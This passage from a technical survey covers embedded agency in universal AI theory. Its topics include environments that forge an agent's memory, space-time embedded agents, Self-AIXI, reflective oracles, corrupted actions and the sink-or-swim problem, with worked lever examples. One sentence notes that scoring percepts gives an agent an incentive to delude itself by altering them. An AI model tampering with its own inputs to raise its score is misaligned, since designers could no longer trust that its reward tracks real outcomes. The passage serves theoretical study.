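In the lever example, the environment could record every payout as a failure and every failure as a payout. The switching policy would then switch levers after a payout and stay after a failure. The second pull would pay out with probability 0.32, and the policy's value would fall from 1.112 to 0.788.

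The agent can detect some forgeries by checking whether its policy would have chosen the recorded actions. The switching policy never pulls right first, so if the agent finds R1 in its memory, the record must be false. Orseau and Ring prove that this test can expose a forgery, but that an environment can also make an unlimited number of changes without being detected by it. The environment lets the record grow by $N$ steps, deletes the last $N/2$, changes the last remaining percept, and repeats. The recorded actions are still the ones the policy would have chosen, because the altered percept comes after all of them. With $N=10$, the environment makes 100 changes in 1,000 steps, and the agent remembers only about 500 steps.

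A reliable clock would let an agent detect the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that reward-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would still be vulnerable. In some environments, these agents' behaviour eventually becomes predictable, so the environment can invent a record with the right length and actions. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can fool a knowledge-seeking agent only finitely often, because the agent's actions remain unpredictable. However, they do not rule out an environment that produces a consistent forgery by systematically rewriting the true record, which might not require prediction.

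In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard suggests giving the agent a small secure memory for cryptographic keys, which it can use to check a larger, vulnerable memory. The agent would then have a reason to protect the secure memory.

Altered memory can also make randomness necessary. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, and the environment erases all its memory except whether the latest pull earned a reward. The first two pulls fail, and each later pull earns a reward if it is on a different lever from the second. After its second pull, a deterministic agent remembers only a failure, as it did before that pull, so it pulls the same lever again and fails forever. An agent that chooses by coin toss earns a reward half the time. Orseau and Ring prove this result for any number of actions $n$, though they give the random agent's average reward as $1/n$, which is correct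 only for two actions. The agent fails only when it repeats its second action, so its average reward is $1-1/n$.

An agent that always pulls right after a payout, and pulls right with probability 0.1 after a failure, does better than one that flips a fair coin, winning about 95% of the time in the long run. Any optimal policy in this environment has to randomise, because every deterministic policy gets nothing.

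An agent that knows its memory may be false must work out which environments could have produced it, without knowing how many steps have passed. For deterministic environments $q$ with prior weights $w_q$, Orseau and Ring propose giving a memory $m$ the probability

$$\sum_{q,\,t,\,a_{1:t}}w_q\,\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma\,|\mathcal{A}|^{t}},$$

where the sum covers every case in which $q$ responds to the actions $a_{1:t}$ by writing $m$ at step $t$. The factor $\gamma_t/\Gamma$ is the share of the total weight that the agent gives to date $t$. Dividing by $|\mathcal{A}|^t$ treats all action sequences of the same length as equally likely. If an environment simply copies the agent's actions into its memory, only one of the roughly one million sequences of 20 lever pulls could have produced a given record of that length.

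Equal weighting avoids a regress. Otherwise, to work out its past actions, the agent would have to simulate earlier choices that depended on its expected future, which includes the choice it is making now. Orseau and Ring suspect there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

### Moving the whole agent into the world

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring put both the code and the memory in the environment, which they call space embedding. The agent's policy $\pi$ reads the latest observation $o$ and returns a world action $a$ and a proposed next policy $\pi'$. The environment returns an observation $o'$ and the actual next policy $\hat\pi$. With a constant discount factor, the value is

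$$V(\pi,h)=\sum_{(a,\pi')}\pi\bigl((a,\pi')\mid o\bigr)\sum_{(o',\hat\pi)}\rho\bigl((o',\hat\pi)\mid h(a,\pi')\bigr)\bigl[u(h')+\gamma V(\hat\pi,h')\bigr],$$

where $h'$ is the history extended by this step. This is their earlier definition for agents with limited resources, except that $\hat\pi$ replaces $\pi'$ in the inner value and the limits on time and memory are gone for now.

Separate actions and observations are no longer necessary. The environment can read the world action from the policy that the agent writes, and can put the observation into the policy that it writes back. Let $\pi'_t$ be what the agent writes at step $t$ and $\pi_{t+1}$ what the environment leaves in its place. For a history $h=\pi_1\pi'_1\pi_2\ldots\pi_t$, the value becomes

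$$V(h)=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h\pi'_t)\bigl[u(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})+\gamma V(h\pi'_t\pi_{t+1})\bigr].$$

One part of the agent is still outside the world. An imaginary, infinitely fast machine computes $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$, the probability that the current policy writes $\pi'_t$. In space-time embedding, Orseau and Ring replace this term with $\rho'(\pi'_t\mid h)$, the probability that the environment writes $\pi'_t$ when it runs the agent on its own hardware. Both steps are now part of the environment's computation. Merging them gives

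$$V(\pi_{1:t})=\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid\pi_{1:t})\bigl[u(\pi_{1:t+1})+\gamma V(\pi_{1:t+1})\bigr],\qquad \pi^*=\arg\max_{|\pi_1|\leq l}V(\pi_1).$$

The recursion contains no actions and no maximisation. The only choice is which initial program $\pi_1$ to use, and the programmers make it before the run begins. They are prepared to write a program of at most $l$ bits, and without this limit the best program might be infinitely long. Later states of the agent can be longer than $l$ bits. The definition needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computing the agent does.

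Suppose programmers are choosing a program for the two levers. A lookup table for the switching policy has a 10% chance of turning into "always left" before the second pull, so its value is $1.112-0.1\times0.162\approx1.096$. If $l$ leaves room for three copies that fail independently, with the action chosen by majority vote, the chance of a wrong majority is 2.8% and the value rises to about 1.107. This ranking accounts for damage and repair, which the ordinary recursion cannot do.

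In the ordinary model, the policy is a function that a theorist can apply to any history, including ones that never occur. In the space-time model, the policy $\pi_1$ is a string of bits in the world's state, and what it does next depends on the physics of the environment. Soares asks what it would mean for the part of a deterministic world labelled "agent" to output something other than what it does output. Defining the Q-value of an untaken action requires an answer, but the space-time recursion avoids the question by comparing only initial programs.

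### What counts as the agent

Orseau and Ring illustrate their model with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. The initial program sets the cells in a small square. The utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial program keeps the heart intact for as long as possible, perhaps by learning to avoid gliders, but it need not contain any representation of this goal.

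The heart may drift out of the original square, and the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may disappear. After the first step, $\pi_t$ is only the part of the world that the utility function scores. That part could even be the whole grid, for example if the utility function counted all live cells. Orseau and Ring leave open whether the agent's identity lies in its initial program, its utility function or something else. The programmers are also part of the environment, so even the choice of $\pi_1$ results from the world's earlier states.

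Hibbard observes that the framework can express any way of embedding an agent but provides no method for calculating $\rho$. Soares similarly objects that a designer who can supply $\rho$ has already described what the agent was supposed to learn about the world. Orseau and Ring themselves say that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

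Limiting the set of possible worlds doesn't solve this problem. Soares considers a predictor that simulates only worlds that run for at most $t$ steps between its observations. Simulating all of them takes more than $t$ steps, so the world that contains the predictor must also run for more than $t$ steps. The predictor therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it could exist.

The utility function is also harder to write. If designers want an agent to make diamonds, they need a way to find diamonds in any state of the world, even if physics turns out not to be based on atoms as they understand them. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem. In the ordinary model, designers can score percepts, whose format they chose, but this gives the agent an incentive to delude itself by altering its percepts.

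*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) makes the analysis somewhat tractable again by assuming that the environment's rules are local and the same everywhere. The theorist picks out regions of the environment's state as the agent's inputs, outputs and interior, and locality gives the agent a definite boundary. Under these assumptions, the size of the interior's state space limits the agent's capacity, and therefore the behaviour it can produce.

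## Agents that must predict their own actions

A realistic agent can judge a change to itself only if it knows what each successor would do. In practice, an agent may not know even what it would do itself in an unfamiliar situation. Another approach gives the agent beliefs about its own future actions as well as its future percepts. The agent predicts what would follow each action, including its own later behaviour, and takes the action whose predicted outcome is best. It plans only one step ahead, because it predicts its later actions instead of choosing them in advance.

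### Self-AIXI

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for good moves, then train a neural network to predict the moves that the search finds. The network guides the next search, so the program reuses its earlier work. AIXI, the best agent for a weighted mixture of all computable environments, has no such network and must search again after every percept. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agent called Self-AIXI, which instead searches no further than the next action and relies on a learned model of its own behaviour.

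Self-AIXI has a mixture $\xi$ over environments and a mixture $\zeta$ over policies. The second predicts the agent's next action as

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi\in\mathcal{P}}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is a class of policies and $\omega(\pi\mid h)$ is the probability, given the agent's past actions, that it is following $\pi$. The value recursion becomes

$$Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)=\sum_{e}\xi(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[u(hae)+\gamma V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(hae)\bigr],\qquad V^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{a}\zeta(a\mid h)\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha),$$

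and the agent takes the action with the highest $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(ha)$. Where AIXI's recursion takes the maximum over later actions, this one averages over the actions the agent predicts.

Suppose the lever agent thinks it is equally likely to be following "always left" or the switching policy. It values a first pull on the left at $0.5\times0.95+0.5\times1.112=1.031$, because it predicts an even chance that it will stay on the left if that pull fails. But after a failure it compares the levers and pulls the right one, because 0.68 is more than 0.32. The actual value of the first pull on the left is therefore 1.112. The pull on the right also rules out "always left", so the agent then believes it is following the switching policy.

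The formula also treats each possible action as evidence about the agent. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to follow "always left" or a policy that starts on the right and then switches after a failure. Pulling left first would show that it follows "always left", worth 0.95, and pulling right would show that it follows the other policy, worth 1.112. The agent therefore pulls right, although the choice of lever does not cause the better second pull. Without this update, both levers would be worth 1.031. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that one equation in the Self-AIXI paper omits the update and, taken literally, would make Self-AIXI follow causal instead of evidential decision theory.

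Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, meaning that the expected gap between the best value under $\xi$ and the value of Self-AIXI's policy goes to zero as the history gets longer. Their argument first assumes that $\mathcal{P}$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. The agent's predictions of its own actions then converge to the truth, so choosing the best next action eventually adds less than any given margin $\beta$ to the value the agent already predicts.

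To show that small one-step gains imply a small overall loss, Catt and colleagues make an assumption about the agent's shortfall, which is the optimal value minus the predicted value. They assume that no action leads to an expected shortfall more than $1+\alpha$ times the one the agent expects on its own path, with $1+\alpha<1/\gamma$. The overall loss is then below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$, or about $18\beta$ for $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.05$. They also ran approximations of both agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two.

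Both assumptions have drawn criticism. Catt and colleagues suggest adding Self-AIXI's policy to the class with some positive weight, but they do not construct a class that contains it. Adding it changes $\zeta$, which may change the policy that maximises predicted value, and the new policy may again be outside the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same loop for two agents that add each other's policies to their beliefs. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that the assumption about shortfalls essentially presupposes the conclusion.

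### Why AIXI cannot predict itself

AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise. AIXI chooses actions by comparing their values under a mixture of all these environments. Because a program cannot compute how far its estimates still have to rise, it cannot determine which action has the higher value. AIXI's actions are therefore harder to compute than any environment in its class, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

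This causes no difficulty as long as AIXI predicts only percepts. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, joint AIXI, that predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence. Its belief is Solomonoff's universal distribution, a mixture of all processes that a program can approximate from below. The probability of the next percept is

$$\xi_U(e\mid ha)=\sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e\mid ha),\qquad w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)},$$

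where $w_i$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$. A hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as by predicting its percepts.

In the lever game, suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the left lever is good and the agent pulls left with probability 0.9. Under the second, the right lever is good and the agent pulls right with probability 0.9. If the agent considers pulling left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and the predicted chance of a payout is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The prediction for the right lever is also 0.74, although one of the levers must be bad. AIXI, which does not learn from its own choices, would predict 0.5 for each.

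An agent that plans several steps ahead in this way follows sequential evidential decision theory. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalises two versions, which differ in whether the agent updates only on its next action or also on the later actions it plans. Joint AIXI updates only on the next action.

Wyeth and Hutter prove a negative result for an environment that returns each action as the next percept. For some infinite sequence of actions, the joint distribution never converges to predicting the copies, and the total probability it gives to the observed percepts falls to zero. AIXI's mixture, by contrast, includes the copying environment as a hypothesis with a fixed prior weight. That hypothesis predicts every copy with certainty, so the probability AIXI gives to the percepts never falls below this weight.

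The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned, because some programs stop producing output. The positive result therefore requires the agent to rescale its predictions at every step so that they add up to 1. The agent then learns to predict every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but the question is open. The harmful action sequences are uncomputable, and we don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

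### Reflective oracles

Agents other than AIXI face this difficulty too. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code and predict each other perfectly. If the first shows heads, the second shows tails, but the first would have predicted this and shown tails too, so no pair of choices is consistent. If each program tries to predict the other by running it, neither ever finishes.

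Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction with an oracle, an imaginary device whose answers are sometimes random. A program can query the oracle about any program $M$ and probability $p$. The oracle returns 1 if the probability that $M$ outputs 1 is greater than $p$, and 0 if it is smaller. If they are equal, it may return either, with any probabilities. $M$ may itself query the same oracle.

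A program can ask an oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case either answer is allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle answers all such questions consistently.

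An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. If the actions have expected utilities $u_0$ and $u_1$ between 0 and 1, it asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\,(1+u_1-u_0)$$

and takes action 1 if the oracle says that this is above one half. After a failure on the left lever, let action 1 be a pull on the right. The probability is then $\tfrac12(1+0.68-0.32)=0.68$, so the agent switches. In matching pennies, the only consistent oracle makes both players choose at random with equal probabilities, which is the game's one Nash equilibrium. In games with several equilibria, each corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the choice of oracle can determine how the agents play.

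An agent can find a program's output probability to any precision by repeating the question with different values of $p$. Ten questions narrow it to an interval of length $1/1024$. If a program sometimes runs forever, the oracle assigns the missing probability to one or more outputs, so the probabilities still add up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues use these properties to show that the class of all policies computable with a given oracle contains a mixture that gives weight to every policy in the class. The class also contains the best policies for agents whose belief about others is such a mixture.

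This solves what game theorists call the grain-of-truth problem, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. A player's belief has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who believe everyone else's strategy comes from that class. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until a chosen step or until anyone defects, and defects from then on. If a player expects the other to start defecting at step 10, the best reply may be to start at step 9, and that strategy is also in the class.

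Later theorems showed that large classes with certain natural properties cannot have a grain of truth. One such property is, roughly, that for every random policy in the class, some deterministic policy always picks an action to which the random one gives at least a fixed probability. The oracle class lacks this property because it contains a policy that goes through a list of all programs and, at step $t$, acts against the oracle's prediction for the $t$-th program. Every deterministic policy therefore disagrees with it at some point. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) gave the first solution of this kind. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that a Bayesian agent has a grain of truth even if its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

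Wyeth and colleagues prove that a version of Self-AIXI's policy is oracle-computable if $\zeta$ and $\xi$ are suitable mixtures over oracle-computable policies and environments, respectively. The agent's policy then belongs to its own policy class, as required, provided that the agent may break ties at random.

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. For at least one such oracle, a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's answers, but the program never indicates how close its estimates are. The solution also requires all agents to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people who reason about each other, but sensible for a single agent that uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment.

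### Beliefs about whole universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends joint prediction by having each hypothesis describe a universe, which is the agent's policy and its environment together, including any other agents. Learning about itself can therefore teach the agent about similar agents, such as copies of the same model.

This matters in a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of an agent. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating has expected value $2q$ and defecting has expected value $q+3(1-q)=3-2q$. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 0.75. An agent that treats its copy's choice as independent of its own always defects, because defecting gains 1 whatever the copy does.

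The paper proves that a prior favouring simple universes always makes the agent's policy informative about its environment, because universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions. It also defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best response given its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. If the agents' beliefs have a grain of truth, their play converges to an approximate equilibrium of this kind. The agents may still misjudge how similar they are, so their play approaches an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under additional conditions.

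The paper introduces a Reflective Universal Inductor to provide the grain of truth, and proves that one exists. This inductor is a predictor for universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. It is an alternative to reflective oracles for agents that must predict one another, although these agents, too, are idealisations with unlimited computing power.

### Corrupted actions

An agent with a model of its own behaviour can also learn that it does not always do what it intends. Samuel Alexander suggested the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. According to Wyeth, AIXI would keep going back into such a room because it would treat its past misbehaviour as a series of poor choices and plan to choose better next time.

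Suppose a shortcut through the room is worth 1 if the robot acts as intended and 0 if radiation scrambles its actions, which happens 40% of the time. A detour is worth 0.8. AIXI values the shortcut at 1 however often it fails. An agent that predicts its own actions learns that the shortcut is worth 0.6 and takes the detour. Empirical Sarsa learned to avoid the whisky for the same reason.

Wyeth's version of such an agent, self-reflective AIXI, plans only one step ahead, as Self-AIXI does. Like joint AIXI, it has a single belief about both actions and percepts, which it computes with a reflective oracle. With the oracle, the probabilities that this joint belief and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures give any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that its actions and environment are connected, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that they are not.

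If corruption always leaves at least some fixed chance of every action, and the oracle class includes the environment, the policy and the pattern of corruption, the agent's predicted values converge to the true values of its corrupted policy, and its choices become nearly optimal given that policy. But the agent doesn't compensate when its actions are consistently swapped. If a robot's left and right motors have crossed wires, self-reflective AIXI selects "left" when it prefers to go left, and turns right. Wyeth considers this reasonable, since a decision theory should identify which action the agent prefers if it has control.

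An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter, hardened AIXI, can learn to select "right" instead. At each step, it works out what it would have chosen in the past and attributes any differences from its actual actions to the environment.

### Sink or swim

An agent's predictions of its own actions can also stop it from carrying out a good plan. In an example that a commenter called Diffractor suggested to Wyeth, an agent on one island wants to reach another. The best plan is to jump in and swim. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

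Suppose staying is worth 0.9, reaching the other island is worth 1, drowning is worth 0, and the agent has one chance to jump. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it would swim, it values jumping at only 0.8, so it stays. Once in the water, it would compare swimming with sinking and certainly swim, but it never jumps, so it never learns this. Catt and colleagues' assumption about shortfalls fails here because the shortfall is 0.2 after jumping and 0 after staying, and no multiple of 0 is as large as 0.2.

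Wyeth tried to replace that assumption with a simpler one, that the agent is confident it will continue to act as it does now. Let $\psi$ be the true environment, which the theorem takes to be deterministic, and let $\pi_S$ be the agent's policy. The theorem states that for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that $\pi_S$ is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal if the agent's belief satisfies

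$$\xi\geq(1-\delta)\,\psi^{\pi_S}.$$

In words, the agent is at least $1-\delta$ sure that its history comes from its own policy acting in the true environment. The idea behind the theorem is sound when the agent's predictions about itself are correct at every history. An agent that always takes the best next action and correctly predicts that it will keep doing so satisfies the same recursion as an optimal agent.

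Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it does not take. This can happen in Sink or swim. Suppose the agent gives weight $1-\delta$ to the correct hypothesis that it stays, and weight $\delta$ to one in which it jumps and then sinks 20% of the time. When it considers jumping, only the second hypothesis is still possible, so the agent values jumping at 0.8 however small $\delta$ is. It therefore loses 0.1 even though it correctly predicts its own behaviour with near certainty.

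The proof needed the agent to value its later choices at least as highly as the best available option. Demski and colleagues assumed this in their theorem about agents that make each choice separately. Wyeth doubts that the self-trust theorem is true as stated, but suggests that a specially chosen oracle might repair it.

### Learning about oneself by exploring

A grain of truth does not guarantee that an agent will explore. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* notes that a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn to act optimally in an unknown environment with other agents. An agent does learn if it uses Thompson sampling, which means acting as if a randomly drawn environment were the true one. If all the agents use this method with the oracle class, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response to the others approaches 1.

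*A Model-Free Universal AI* repairs Self-AIXI in a similar way. With probability $\tau$, the agent picks its action at random. With two actions and $\tau=0.1$, it takes each action at least 5% of the time, so its predictions after an unusual action can be at most about 20 times less accurate than those along its usual path. Each further unusual action multiplies this limit by 20. But the error along the usual path shrinks to zero, so the error after any fixed number of unusual actions also shrinks to zero. The paper proves that this version of Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal without the criticised assumption about shortfalls. The proof still requires the agent's class of policies to include its own, and the remaining loss depends on $\tau$.

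The same method of proof applies to AIQI, the paper's own agent, which predicts its return directly. AIQI observes each return only after a delay, so it adds past returns to its records at regular intervals. Suppose values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.9$, and the designer wants the agent to end up within 0.1 of the best value. The theorem's conditions are met if AIQI acts at random at most once in 1,000 steps, measures returns over 66 steps and adds a return to each record every 104 steps. AIQI has to learn from a record of its own behaviour. If it learned from an agent that always sank after jumping, it would predict a low value for jumping even if AIQI itself would swim.

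Random exploration is dangerous when mistakes are permanent. With $\tau=0.1$, an agent that jumps has a 5% chance of choosing to sink. This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which compares the agent's value with the best value achievable from its present history, because both are 0 after the agent drowns. Catt and colleagues point out that agents meeting some stricter standards of long-run optimality die with certainty.

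### Assuming control or learning about it

An agent that plans its whole course of action in advance, like AIXI, solves sink or swim easily. It chooses jumping and swimming as a single plan, so it never doubts that it will swim after it jumps. But with the same confidence, the robot goes back into the radioactive room. Wyeth suspects that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that takes its future control for granted cannot learn that something interferes with that control.

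An agent that considers replacing its policy with one it has never tried has no experience of being that successor. Wyeth and Hutter note that it is unclear how an agent with a reflective oracle would treat repeated self-improvement, since such an agent already has unlimited computing power.

A designer could give the agent a strong initial belief that it will carry out its plans, which experience could later correct. At 95% confidence, the agent on the island jumps, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. The robot tries the shortcut at first, then switches to the detour after enough failures. But if something in the water also scrambles the island agent's actions, the agent may drown on its first attempt and never use what it learned.
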